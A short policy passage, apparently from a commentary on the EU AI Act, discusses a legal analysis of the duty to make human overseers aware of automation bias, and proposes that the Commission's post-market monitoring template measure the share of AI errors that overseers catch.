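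*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce and falls mainly on providers, even though how an organisation uses the system can also cause the bias. This criticism seems right, because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the benefits agency can count the errors its reviewers miss and give them enough time to search. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after they reach the market. If the template asked for the share of the AI's errors that overseers catch, regulators would have something to measure.
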